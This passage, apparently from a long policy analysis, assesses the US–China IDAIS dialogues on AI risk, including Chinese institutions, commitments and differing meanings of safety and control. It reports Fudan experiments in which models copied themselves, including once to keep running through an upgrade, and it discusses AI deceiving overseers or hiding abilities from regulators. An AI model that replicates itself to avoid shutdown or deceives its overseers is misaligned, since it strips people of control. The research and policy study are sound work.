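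Stix and Maas suggested joint work on subjects including military AI, disinformation and protecting citizens from authorities who use technology to shape what they believe. The IDAIS scientists said little or nothing about any of these. Stix and Maas could recommend them because the two groups of researchers presumably had similar political assumptions and differed mainly over which dangers to put first. American and Chinese participants, however, could end up arguing over the subjects themselves.

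ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues made the case for cooperation between cultures in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they argued that mistrust and misunderstanding are often bigger obstacles than fundamental differences in ethics. They thought countries could make progress without first settling philosophical questions or decades of political tension, and without all adopting the same standards. They wanted academics to work out where agreement was necessary and where it was possible, and they recommended translating important documents and exchanging researchers.

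Guest and colleagues cited this paper several times and thanked ÓhÉigeartaigh for his comments, but they cited neither Sunstein nor Stix and Maas. One of the three past events they used as models was a series of workshops on AI ethics and governance for participants from Eastern and Western countries. Those workshops did not focus on catastrophic risk, so the organisers knew that a broader dialogue was possible.

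### Where the reasoning is weakest

Sunstein's theory of incompletely theorized agreements describes people who reach a decision without agreeing on principles, such as judges who still have to decide the case in front of them. The theory supports signing the red lines without a shared philosophy, but it offers much less support for leaving out political content, because the IDAIS scientists have reached no decision about that subject and so have no agreement on it.

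Stix and Maas acknowledged that people who skip over a disagreement to reach a practical agreement may not know where that agreement will break down, and may end a conversation that would have led them to a better policy. Guest and colleagues hoped that technical work would make harder discussions easier later, but after five meetings, the published statements show no sign that the scientists have moved on to political content.

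Stix and Maas thought the worst outcome would be an agreement on vague principles, which would hide the disagreement without producing a usable policy. *Lost in Translation* (2026) supports that concern. Its participants reported that widely used AI ethics frameworks often fail in new settings because they rely on particular cultural assumptions about ideas such as harm and fairness.

The optimism of ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also applies only partly here. Better translation can clear up misunderstandings, but many Americans would object to China's content rules even if they understood them perfectly.

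The most serious weakness is the assumption that people can agree on a practice now and settle the principle later. That approach works fairly well for self-replication, because whether an AI system has copied itself doesn't depend on anyone's politics. It works less well for misuse, because the safeguards that the London signatories recommended also serve content security, and scientists can agree that developers should use these safeguards without agreeing on what the safeguards should block.

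## What has the narrow agenda achieved?

The dialogues' most certain achievement is that senior Chinese and Western scientists have agreed in writing, five times, that AI could cause a catastrophe, and have proposed ways to prevent one. Since the first meeting, Chinese institutions have set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, Chinese companies have signed safety commitments, and Chinese researchers have tested models for some of the dangers on the Beijing list. IDAIS signatories were involved in much of this. But the evidence that the dialogues caused any of it is mainly the timing and the overlap in people involved, and other explanations are usually at least as good.

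Supporters have made larger claims. Gardels wrote of the "historic significance" of the Venice statement, which he called the first consensus between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. His institute had co-hosted the meeting, and many of the same scientists had already signed joint statements at Ditchley and in Beijing. Fu Ying was more measured, according to China-US Focus. She said that Chinese scientists keep in close contact with their foreign peers and are "broadly aligned in their thinking on AI safety issues", and added that few people saw much promise in US–China cooperation on AI.

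### Signatories with access to government

Several Chinese signatories could carry ideas into government. Xue Lan, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. IDAIS lists two signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT): Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and Hu Naying. Both hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the industry ministry's guidance and has organised safety commitments by Chinese companies.

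Fu, Xue and Zeng were already worried about losing control of AI before IDAIS began. In 2019, Fu led work on principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable. Xue chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021 calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. Zeng warned the United Nations Security Council about human extinction in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting.

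Chinese officials were also using similar language early on. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American non-profit that works on AI risk, quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of public statements. In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang described human control over AI as a red line, according to Concordia AI's review of that year, *AI Safety in China*. Two months later, the scientists took their own red lines to officials in Beijing. The organisers reported that those officials were enthusiastic, but the officials may simply have recognised a position their premier had already taken.

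The *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the Politburo's 24 members, together with Andrew Yao and two American technology executives. Later that month he met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. The official summaries don't specify which risks came up in either conversation.

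These meetings show that IDAIS scientists can reach very senior people, but the leadership also hears from others. Zheng Nanning, the computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. That July he warned publicly that AI systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public comment by him on the subject.

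### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The most plausible result of the dialogues is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of its origins, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Guest also co-wrote the guide to Track II dialogues with Fynn Heide, so he knew IDAIS and the people around it well.

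CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and that its website was only in English. Its main role was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test advanced models itself, although some of its members did.

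Singer and colleagues single out four people who helped build it: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. All four had signed IDAIS statements, and Yao had co-founded the series. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the launch with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The Shanghai institute later co-hosted an IDAIS meeting.

The document that CnAISDA circulated in Paris also resembles the IDAIS statements. It proposes that scientists and governments agree on red lines and set early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The scientists had used the same concepts in Beijing and Venice. But the document also calls for joint efforts against disinformation, which the IDAIS scientists had not mentioned since Ditchley. Some of the same people therefore adopted a broader agenda through a Chinese organization than in the statements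 they had signed with their Western colleagues.

Singer and colleagues nevertheless trace the association mainly to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. China took part, and Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce the first two AI safety institutes. Some leading Chinese experts then wanted an institute of their own so that they could join the official conversation. Singer and colleagues treat the Ditchley statement as one of several international influences, along with a one-sentence warning about extinction that Chinese scientists had signed in May 2023.

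The next steps also took place largely outside IDAIS. In June 2024, Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not say which risks it should cover. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute. The Venice meeting in September included a session on AI safety institutes. That month, Zeng also showed a slide at the United Nations naming a Chinese network much like the one that later emerged. But by then Chinese experts had been discussing the idea for at least three months.

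Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the association mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions, and less because it feared a catastrophe. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed in July 2025 that the association had government support. Progress in Chinese models is a less likely reason for its founding, because plans for the association were already well advanced in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the model that led many foreigners to believe China had caught up.

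Bletchley supplied the model for the association, and the party probably approved it because it wanted to be represented abroad. IDAIS may have helped less visibly, by giving the association's builders regular contact with each other and with foreign scientists, and a set of ideas they had already agreed on. An interview with one of the four could test this. The builders might well have created something similar without the dialogues, since they also met foreign experts at official summits and through the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio.

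### Company commitments and a risk framework

Among companies, Zhipu AI is the most suggestive example of the dialogues' possible influence. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers promised to set risk thresholds and to act when a model reached them. Another Chinese company, 01.AI, joined in February 2025, almost a year after its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had met the IDAIS scientists. But leading developers in other countries made the same promise in Seoul, so the summit alone is enough to explain Zhipu's decision.

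In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Their promises included setting up safety teams, testing their models, protecting their data and infrastructure, and being more open about how their models work. Singer and colleagues describe the commitments as a domestic version of the Seoul ones. None of the promises is a red line. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, the IDAIS signatories who hold posts in the alliance, are first known to have signed an IDAIS statement in July 2025, seven months after the companies made their commitments.

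The alliance released an updated version at CnAISDA's session of the World AI Conference that July, and five more companies had joined by then. The signatories also promised to take part in international dialogues on AI safety and to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. They did not name those settings, and the new text omitted an earlier reference to AI agents and robots. Nothing in the text commits companies to address the dangers that IDAIS chose to focus on.

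The risk framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is closer to the IDAIS agenda. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice, and others signed the one in Shanghai, as did Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse. The framework sets red lines and earlier warning signs for each danger. An accompanying report evaluates whether 18 leading models have crossed either.

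The work must have begun well before the Shanghai meeting. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed "yellow lines" and "red lines" for AI at the World AI Conference in July 2024, four months after the scientists issued the Beijing list. He may have taken the term "red lines" from them, from the premier or from common usage. Concordia AI compares the framework to those that AI developers around the world had already published. Tse and the laboratory's staff followed those frameworks closely, so theirs would probably have looked much the same without IDAIS.

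### Research on self-replication

Nine months after the scientists drew the Beijing red line on self-replication, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed such a line (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They told two freely available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to make working copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten attempts and Alibaba's in nine. OpenAI and Google had rated their own, generally more capable, models as posing little risk of self-replication.

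The Fudan team then tested more models. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves without human help, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. More capable models generally did better. The team said the results gave governments time to prepare.

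The first paper's title suggests a clearer conclusion about the Beijing red line than the results support. In the main experiments, the researchers asked the systems to copy themselves, so these experiments showed that the systems could replicate, not that they would do so against people's wishes. In one later test, a system copied itself without being explicitly told to, but it had been told to keep itself running through an upgrade. The researchers also gave the systems access to the machines that received the copies.

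*SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark, grades self-replication by difficulty. It counts both a copy on the same machine and a copy on a neighbouring one as replication, but treats the second as much harder and more dangerous. In its tests, eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, but a single success rate like this can hide a large difference in risk.

The Fudan papers are among the best Chinese evidence on any of the five red lines, but it is hard to credit the dialogues with them. Pan and colleagues mentioned "international consensus statements" that list self-replication as a red line, which fits the Beijing text. They also cited the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017, and the risk policies of American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in 2023, before the Beijing meeting. The 2025 paper quotes a ministerial statement from Seoul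 on the same danger. Better models also made the work possible, and the model that copied itself most often in the first study was Chinese.

Pan Xudong, who led the research, signed an IDAIS statement only in July 2025, after both papers were out, so in his case the research may have led to the invitation. His team could bring evidence on AI escaping human control, one of the subjects of the Shanghai meeting.

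Neither model in the team's first study ever refused the instruction to copy itself. Pan and colleagues recommended that developers train models to refuse such instructions, and work on dangerous behaviour as well as on "content safety". Chinese developers already knew how to train models to refuse requests, because they had to make public chatbots refuse political questions.

### Common ground in official and company documents

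Siddiqui and colleagues studied what governments and companies had written for audiences at home, leaving out international declarations such as the IDAIS statements. If Chinese and American documents of this kind raised the same dangers, the agreement at IDAIS would reflect more than politeness among scientists.

The team graded the overlap on each subject in its 44 documents as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the material pointed to different understandings or priorities.

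| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | too little transparency for users; poor reliability | using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
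| Weak | privacy | risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The IDAIS agenda falls mostly under dangerous capabilities, where the two countries' documents overlapped only moderately. Both mentioned biological and chemical weapons, although the American documents did so more often. The Chinese documents showed some concern about self-replication and escape from human oversight, but the American ones showed much more. If the scientists had chosen the subjects on which the two countries already agreed most, they would have discussed reliability and transparency. This supports the view that they chose catastrophic risks because those risks worried them.

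The results also suggest that the dialogues could add something on weapons and loss of control, where the documents agreed only in part. Each government might learn something new about the other country's experts from a joint statement on those risks. Chinese and American officials hardly need scientists to tell them that AI products should be reliable.

The study has several weaknesses as a guide to choosing topics for dialogue. The American half relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the study came out. Of the 30 Chinese documents, 13 came from companies, compared with three of the 14 American ones. The team resolved disagreements about grades by discussion and did not measure how consistently different researchers classified the same passage. Some grades could also overstate how much the two countries agree.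 Almost any government will endorse bringing interested groups together, and two governments that do so in writing may still want to include quite different groups.

The main limitation is that the team compared documents rather than dialogues, and common ground between documents can't show whether a conversation would change anyone's mind. A single set of documents from spring 2024 also can't show whether IDAIS brought the two countries closer together. To find that out, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with later documents and rule out the effects of summits and better models. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended case studies of actual dialogues and interviews with experts.

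Their advice may itself have had some influence. They suggested that the two governments discuss how to keep advanced AI away from non-state groups, and in 2026 the London scientists, whose meeting Siddiqui's employer organised, made such groups their main subject. But the London signatories also had a more immediate reason, because they thought serious cyberattacks by such groups were close.

### Few obligations and little public evidence

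The IDAIS statements are not binding. In the Venice statement, signatories wrote that developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. None of the Chinese initiatives described above requires them to do so. The Shanghai framework is a guideline, the company commitments are voluntary, and CnAISDA had no power to inspect a model. Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping in July 2026, have since spoken more openly about loss of control, but their speeches do not require developers to test for it.

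China's chatbot standard shows how far the scientists' priorities were from the rules companies have to work with. The technical document of February 2024 that preceded it mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues report that the drafters removed this from a later version. They did so even though the Beijing meeting took place the month after the document appeared and some institutions were involved in both IDAIS and the standard.

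Outsiders also have few ways to check whether companies keep their promises. In 2025, CAICT and the alliance opened a website with short descriptions of 43 common practices for meeting the commitments. The *Special Edition* found the descriptions too general to reveal much about any one company. A reader could learn that companies test their models for safety, but not which dangers a particular company tests for, what it found, or whether it has ever held back a model as a result.

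## Do Chinese and Western signatories mean the same thing by safety?

When a Chinese company promises to test its models for safety, it may mean testing whether they help people make nerve agents, what they say about Taiwan, or both. The companies that signed the 2025 commitments did not say which. In the bilingual text of their framework, *anquan* in the Chinese title becomes "security and safety" in the English. The IDAIS scientists have been clearer, because they name the dangers that worry them. The Chinese and Western signatories seem to mean much the same thing by weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. They may disagree about who should control an AI system, whose values it should follow or who counts as a malicious user, which the statements do not settle.

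A Chinese official could believe safety covers both catastrophes and political content, while an American believes it covers only catastrophes, and they would still agree about everything on the IDAIS agenda. The dialogues wouldn't be hiding their disagreement, since China publishes its content rules. Critics have a stronger case if the political meaning of safety also affects the subjects on the agenda, so that two people can sign the same sentence about control or misuse and expect different consequences.

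### One catalogue and one regulator

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese officials released in September 2025, covers both political content and catastrophic risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the framework. They include "information content risks", job losses, emotional dependence on chatbots, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that people can no longer control.

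The entries on catastrophe are fairly specific. The drafters warned that terrorists and extremists might use AI systems to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and proposed keeping sensitive material on those subjects out of training data. To guard against loss of control, they proposed circuit breakers and a "one-click control" for extreme situations, and they wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. Most of this could have come from an IDAIS statement. Seven months later, the London scientists recommended similar filtering of biology training data.

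The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the filing system for chatbots, guided work on the framework. Two organisations under it released the text: TC260, the committee behind the chatbot standard, and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre. Experts from state technical institutes, universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

The same regulator is therefore responsible for political content and for much of the official thinking about catastrophe. That could help people who worry about catastrophe, because a regulator that can already keep a chatbot off the market could also test for weapons knowledge. But officials who have spent years controlling content might apply their usual understanding of harm and control to the new dangers.

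### Does political content come first?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers were mistaking similar wording for agreement. Colville's main example was the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had called evidence of "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and elsewhere. Colville replied that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the chatbot standard, whose list of risks begins with violations of core socialist values. The companies therefore probably understood "AI safety and security" in the commitments much as the standard's drafters did, as a party-led effort that "puts political security first".

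The overlap is good evidence of what Chinese companies have to do, but weaker evidence of what they meant when they signed the commitments, because a company can use *anquan* in one sense with a content regulator and in another with foreign developers. Zhipu, for example, had also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Colville wrote that scientists and policymakers "are right to seek dialogue on AI's catastrophic risks", but thought it a mistake to conclude from such talks that the two countries agree about safety in general.

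Sheehan and Singer, whom Colville criticised by name, accept much of this. They describe control of politically sensitive content as "the core driver of China's binding AI regulations to date" and do not expect that to change. But they see the new entries in Framework 2.0 as an attempt to prepare for large-scale dangers.

Their interpretation depends partly on the framework's audience, which Sheehan and Singer concluded was mainly domestic. That makes the text a better guide to what officials think than one written mainly for foreigners, which could be little more than diplomacy. The drafters did publish an English translation, and they presented the first version as a way of carrying out China's international initiative on AI governance. But the regulator released version 2.0 to a domestic audience during an annual cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting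 the following week. Chinese standards bodies also act on the framework. TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to apply it four months after the first version came out, and invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks ten days after the second.

Singer organises talks between American and Chinese AI experts and so has a professional interest in finding common ground. But the dates are public and support the conclusion. Colville's article does not cover Framework 2.0, and its account of the binding rules is compatible with Sheehan and Singer's. The framework is not binding. A Chinese standard that set a pass mark for weapons knowledge, as one already does for political questions, would be much better evidence of convergence.

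### Who is supposed to be in control?

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and said that AI must remain "always under human control". The Chinese term for loss of control in the speech, *shikong* (失控), also appears in the Chinese version of the IDAIS statement from London. MIRI quoted the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control.

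Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies was more cautious in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference. Xi had spoken in January about losing control of future technologies in general, but Arcesati knew of no earlier occasion when he had applied the phrase to AI. Arcesati thought it probably did refer to AI systems going wrong, but was less sure that Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the way that AI safety researchers do.

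Part of the difficulty is that Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控), which can mean several things. According to Arcesati, they may mean that the party has political control, that systems are secure against hackers, or that China does not depend on foreign technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, pointed to another meaning, that people should keep their own judgement and power in a world full of AI.

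China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used the same word in an April 2025 essay on national security that also covered espionage, terrorism and Taiwanese independence. Chen wanted AI and other new technologies to be "safe, reliable and controllable", a common official slogan. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* treats this as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. That is possible, but Chen's ministry is also responsible for political security, and the slogan fits every meaning on Arcesati's list.

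Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" in two ways. One is the familiar fear that people will be unable to stop an AI system. The other is the fear that "knowledge and capabilities" relating to weapons will spread to people who should not have them. An AI system could cause the second problem while doing exactly what its user asked.

These meanings overlap most on loss of control, where the IDAIS scientists need them to. A model that copies itself to avoid being shut down is out of control in almost any sense. Sheehan and Singer observed that a system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control, so an authoritarian government has as much reason to fear such a model as anyone else.

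The meanings differ when a model obeys people the state does not want it to help. If Chinese citizens used a freely available model to organise a protest, and it did everything they asked, an IDAIS scientist would not call that loss of control, but a Chinese security official might, because the state would no longer control what people could do with the technology.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave a more hopeful reading of Xi's speech in the same collection. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks on AI or mention it in passing, but Xi gave it a prominent place and called for an early warning system. In Lu's view, Chinese models are now close to the best in the world, so China's leaders have more reason to show foreigners that they share their concerns. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

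Arcesati suggested watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry, but either kind of fear could lead to tighter regulation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina, expected more pre-release tests of what models can do. The London scientists would welcome tests of a model's ability to hack a power grid, but more testing would support Colville's argument if the tests consist mostly of questions about party history.

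### Whose values should an AI system follow?

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Shanghai in 2025, scientists called for AI to be "aligned with human intentions and values". The Chinese title of their statement on the IDAIS website translates as "Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems to safeguard human well-being". The Chinese word for alignment, *duiqi* (对齐), is a technical loan translation that literally means lining things up. It has no obvious political meaning, but neither the Chinese nor the English wording makes clear which humans AI should be aligned with.

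The examples of misbehaviour partly show whose intentions matter. The scientists were concerned about AI systems that undermine "their creators' safety and control efforts", so in practice the developers' intentions matter most. But a developer that serves the Chinese public has to uphold core socialist values, so it must also intend its model to uphold them.

In April 2025 Alibaba and a state standards institute published a report on large language models, with a chapter on safety. Alibaba trains its models on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. Before release, it has people and software attack the models to find weaknesses. It also uses Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic in which a model judges answers against written principles. An engineer at a Western company would recognise all of these methods. But Alibaba tailors its training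 data to Chinese regulations and culture, and Concordia AI found that its safety work was mostly about complying with Chinese rules. The report did not discuss catastrophic risks.

Technical research also covers official values. A team at Beijing Foreign Studies University built a test in Chinese and English from the core socialist values, which include prosperity, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. The researchers looked for the artificial neurons that became active when a model dealt with each value, then switched some of them off to see whether the model would still support that value. Western researchers use similar methods to look inside a model for the source of its behaviour.

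More general wording has the same problem. In his 2026 speech, Xi called for "humanity's common values" to shape the values of AI. China's foreign ministry had listed those values in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Few Western scientists would object to any of these, but most would not accept the Chinese government's account of what democracy requires. According to China Daily, a Chinese initiative for scientific associations asked AI developers in April 2026 to uphold common human values and to respect differences between countries' social systems. A government can agree to both and still decide for itself what its chatbots may tell people about elections.

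Political differences matter less for the problem the scientists discussed in Shanghai, which was AI systems deceiving the people responsible for them. A model that hides its abilities from a Chinese regulator is misaligned in the same way as one that hides them from a company in California, and researchers can study the deception without deciding whose politics are better. Political differences matter again once an alignment technique works, because a technique that makes a model reliably follow its developer's intentions would also make it follow a censor's instructions more reliably. The phrase "human intentions and values" therefore describes a shared technical goal fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what a properly aligned system would do for the public.

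### Who is a non-state actor?

The London statement of April 2026 allows a more direct comparison, because Tsinghua AIR published it in both languages. The institute calls the English version the original and the Chinese an official translation. Each has a footnote explaining what the signatories meant by "non-state actors", and the two footnotes differ more than a translator would normally allow.

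| | English footnote | Chinese footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | "individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities" | groups or individuals acting without a government's authorisation (未经政府授权) |
| Motive | none given | ideology and economic interests, among others |
| Intent and ability to misuse AI | required | not mentioned |

A suspicious reader could find this difference important, because the Chinese government often treats unauthorised groups with an ideology, including unregistered churches and organisations of exiles, as a threat in themselves. Such a group would be a non-state actor under the Chinese footnote alone, even if it had no intention of harming anyone, whereas the English footnote covers only people who intend to misuse AI and are able to.

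The rest of the statement makes that reading unlikely. Both versions introduce these actors as "malicious" and give terrorist groups and lone individuals as examples. The harms are cyberattacks on essential services and the release of dangerous pathogens, neither of which resembles political dissent. Descriptions of terrorists also commonly mention ideology. British law, for example, includes an ideological cause in its definition of terrorism.

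Politics can hardly explain some of the loose translation. The signatories wrote in English that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" were at stake, but the Chinese figures are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. In English they asked states to "commit to prevention efforts", and in Chinese to commit to working together on prevention. The "domestic capacity" to evaluate models is translated with *zizhu* (自主), which can also mean independent or self-reliant. The translators most likely worked quickly or from a different draft.

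A more practical difference between the footnotes concerns hackers who work for a government. The English definition could include a private company that breaks into foreign networks for an intelligence agency, since the company is arguably a "non-governmental entity". The Chinese definition excludes the company because it has a government's authorisation. Governments do use private hackers, and an agreement based on the Chinese wording would not restrain them.

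The word "terrorist" may cause more trouble than either footnote, though it is the same in both versions. In the sample test questions Colville examined, academic research and public artwork can count as "terrorism and extremism". In its 2023 initiative, China likewise asks countries to act together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, "extremist forces" (极端势力) and international criminal gangs. The London signatories welcomed cooperation between developers and the police, but a Western company given a list of suspected extremists by the Chinese police could not assume that everyone on it had tried to build a weapon.

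### The same clause with two different tests

This kind of ambiguity could matter. Suppose two countries agree that no developer may release an advanced model without a safety case showing that the model is safe and under effective human control. Under the agreement, each country's regulator chooses the tests.

In a hypothetical example, the regulator in Country A worries about models that escape. It gives a model ten opportunities to copy itself to another computer without approval, and fails the model if it does so even once. The regulator in Country B worries about political content. It asks the model 300 forbidden questions and requires it to refuse at least 95% of them, the same pass mark as in China's chatbot standard.

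| Hypothetical model | Copied itself | Refused political questions | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lark | 4 of 10 attempts | 294 of 300 (98%) | fails | passes |
| Heron | 0 of 10 attempts | 150 of 300 (50%) | passes | fails |

Both regulators have followed the agreement and can truthfully report that they release only models with a satisfactory safety case, yet they have reached opposite conclusions about the same two models.

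This may matter little while each regulator deals only with its own market. The danger grows if regulators accept each other's certificates. The IDAIS scientists suggested this in Venice when they asked governments to recognise one another's safety frameworks. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, according to the *Special Edition*. Under such a system, Country A would have to admit Lark, which can copy itself.

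Country B would have to admit Heron, but would soon notice the problem, because anyone can ask a chatbot about politics. Country A might not learn what Lark can do until the model did it. Misunderstandings about catastrophic risk would therefore tend to last longer than those about content.

The Venice proposal is more precise than the clause in this example because it refers to the Beijing red lines, which include self-replication. A regulator that followed the proposal would have rejected Lark. The difficulty arises when officials or companies shorten a specific list of dangers to the word "safety", as the Chinese companies largely did in their commitments. A real regulator could also run both tests, and Framework 2.0 suggests that Chinese officials may eventually want to.

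### What better definitions can do

In Shanghai the scientists asked for red lines that are "verifiable", and Concordia AI adds in the *Special Edition* that they should be "behavioral". A behavioural red line concerns something observers can see a system do. When the Fudan researchers tested for self-replication, they looked for a separate working copy of the model. A Communist and a libertarian would find the same number of copies if they agreed in advance on technical details, such as whether a copy on the same computer counts.

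This approach works well for self-replication and for many cyberattacks, where a system either gets into a computer or does not. It is harder to apply to deception, because a researcher has to show that the system was misleading people rather than making a mistake. The Beijing red line on power seeking is harder still to apply, since it forbids a system to increase its influence "unduly", and people will disagree about what counts as undue. Misuse cannot be judged from the system's behaviour alone, because a model can give the same answer about a virus to a vaccine researcher and to a terrorist, and someone has to tell them apart.

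Another reply to the critics is that the Chinese scientists know which kind of safety they are discussing. MIRI's collection of Chinese statements includes Andrew Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao also pointed to the argument that people may struggle to control AI once it is smarter than they are. Zeng Yi told the public meeting on Capitol Hill in 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence from causing a catastrophe. These warnings would make little sense if the scientists took safety to mean keeping a chatbot from criticising the party. The Fudan researchers explicitly distinguished the two subjects in their advice to developers.

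Scholars and officials outside the dialogues make similar distinctions. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that people might use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong discussed how hard it is to keep increasingly capable systems under control, then noted that Xi had "framed the issue more broadly" by pairing security with prosperity.

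Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, told an audience at Alibaba in April 2025 that the existential risk from AI mattered more than its dangers to national or military security, according to Concordia AI. He said China and the United States share concerns about existential risk and about keeping advanced AI from irresponsible actors. He had already argued for taking existential risk seriously in a Chinese journal run by the party's main newspaper. Warnings to Chinese readers are stronger evidence of sincere concern than warnings at an international meeting, where a speaker might be telling foreigners what they want to hear.

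These examples are good evidence that the signatories understand one another, but weaker evidence about the institutions that would have to carry out an agreement. Yao and Stuart Russell do not decide what Chinese and American regulators test for. Lu Chuanying also wanted the government to put existential risk on the national security agenda. That would give the issue more attention but also bring it closer to the officials who deal with political security, some of whom may distinguish the two less carefully than he does.

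Glossaries could help clarify terms. Guest and colleagues recommended one in their 2023 guide, and experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have drawn one up for AI and national security. A useful entry on "control" would list the meanings Arcesati identified and specify which one a given statement uses. An entry on "alignment" could at least record that the signatories had not agreed whose values they meant. A glossary would not make them agree, and it would bind a regulator only if the governments wrote its definitions into their rules.

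The London footnote defines only one term, yet its Chinese and English versions give different numbers of lives at stake. IDAIS publishes its statements in both languages, so bilingual experts could compare the versions line by line before anyone signs. This would take an afternoon and would at least ensure that the numbers match.

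## Which risks are both political and catastrophic?

Mass disinformation, AI that manipulates public opinion, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) are political content, but they could also help cause a catastrophe. A false announcement could convince a nuclear-armed government that it was under attack, or send people the wrong way in a flood. The IDAIS scientists have hardly mentioned these risks since Ditchley, although governments and other scientists list them alongside cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Judging by the experiments of 2025 and 2026, the omission has mattered little so far for gradual changes in opinion, but it may matter more in a crisis that lasts only hours.

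### Disinformation beside cyberattacks and biology

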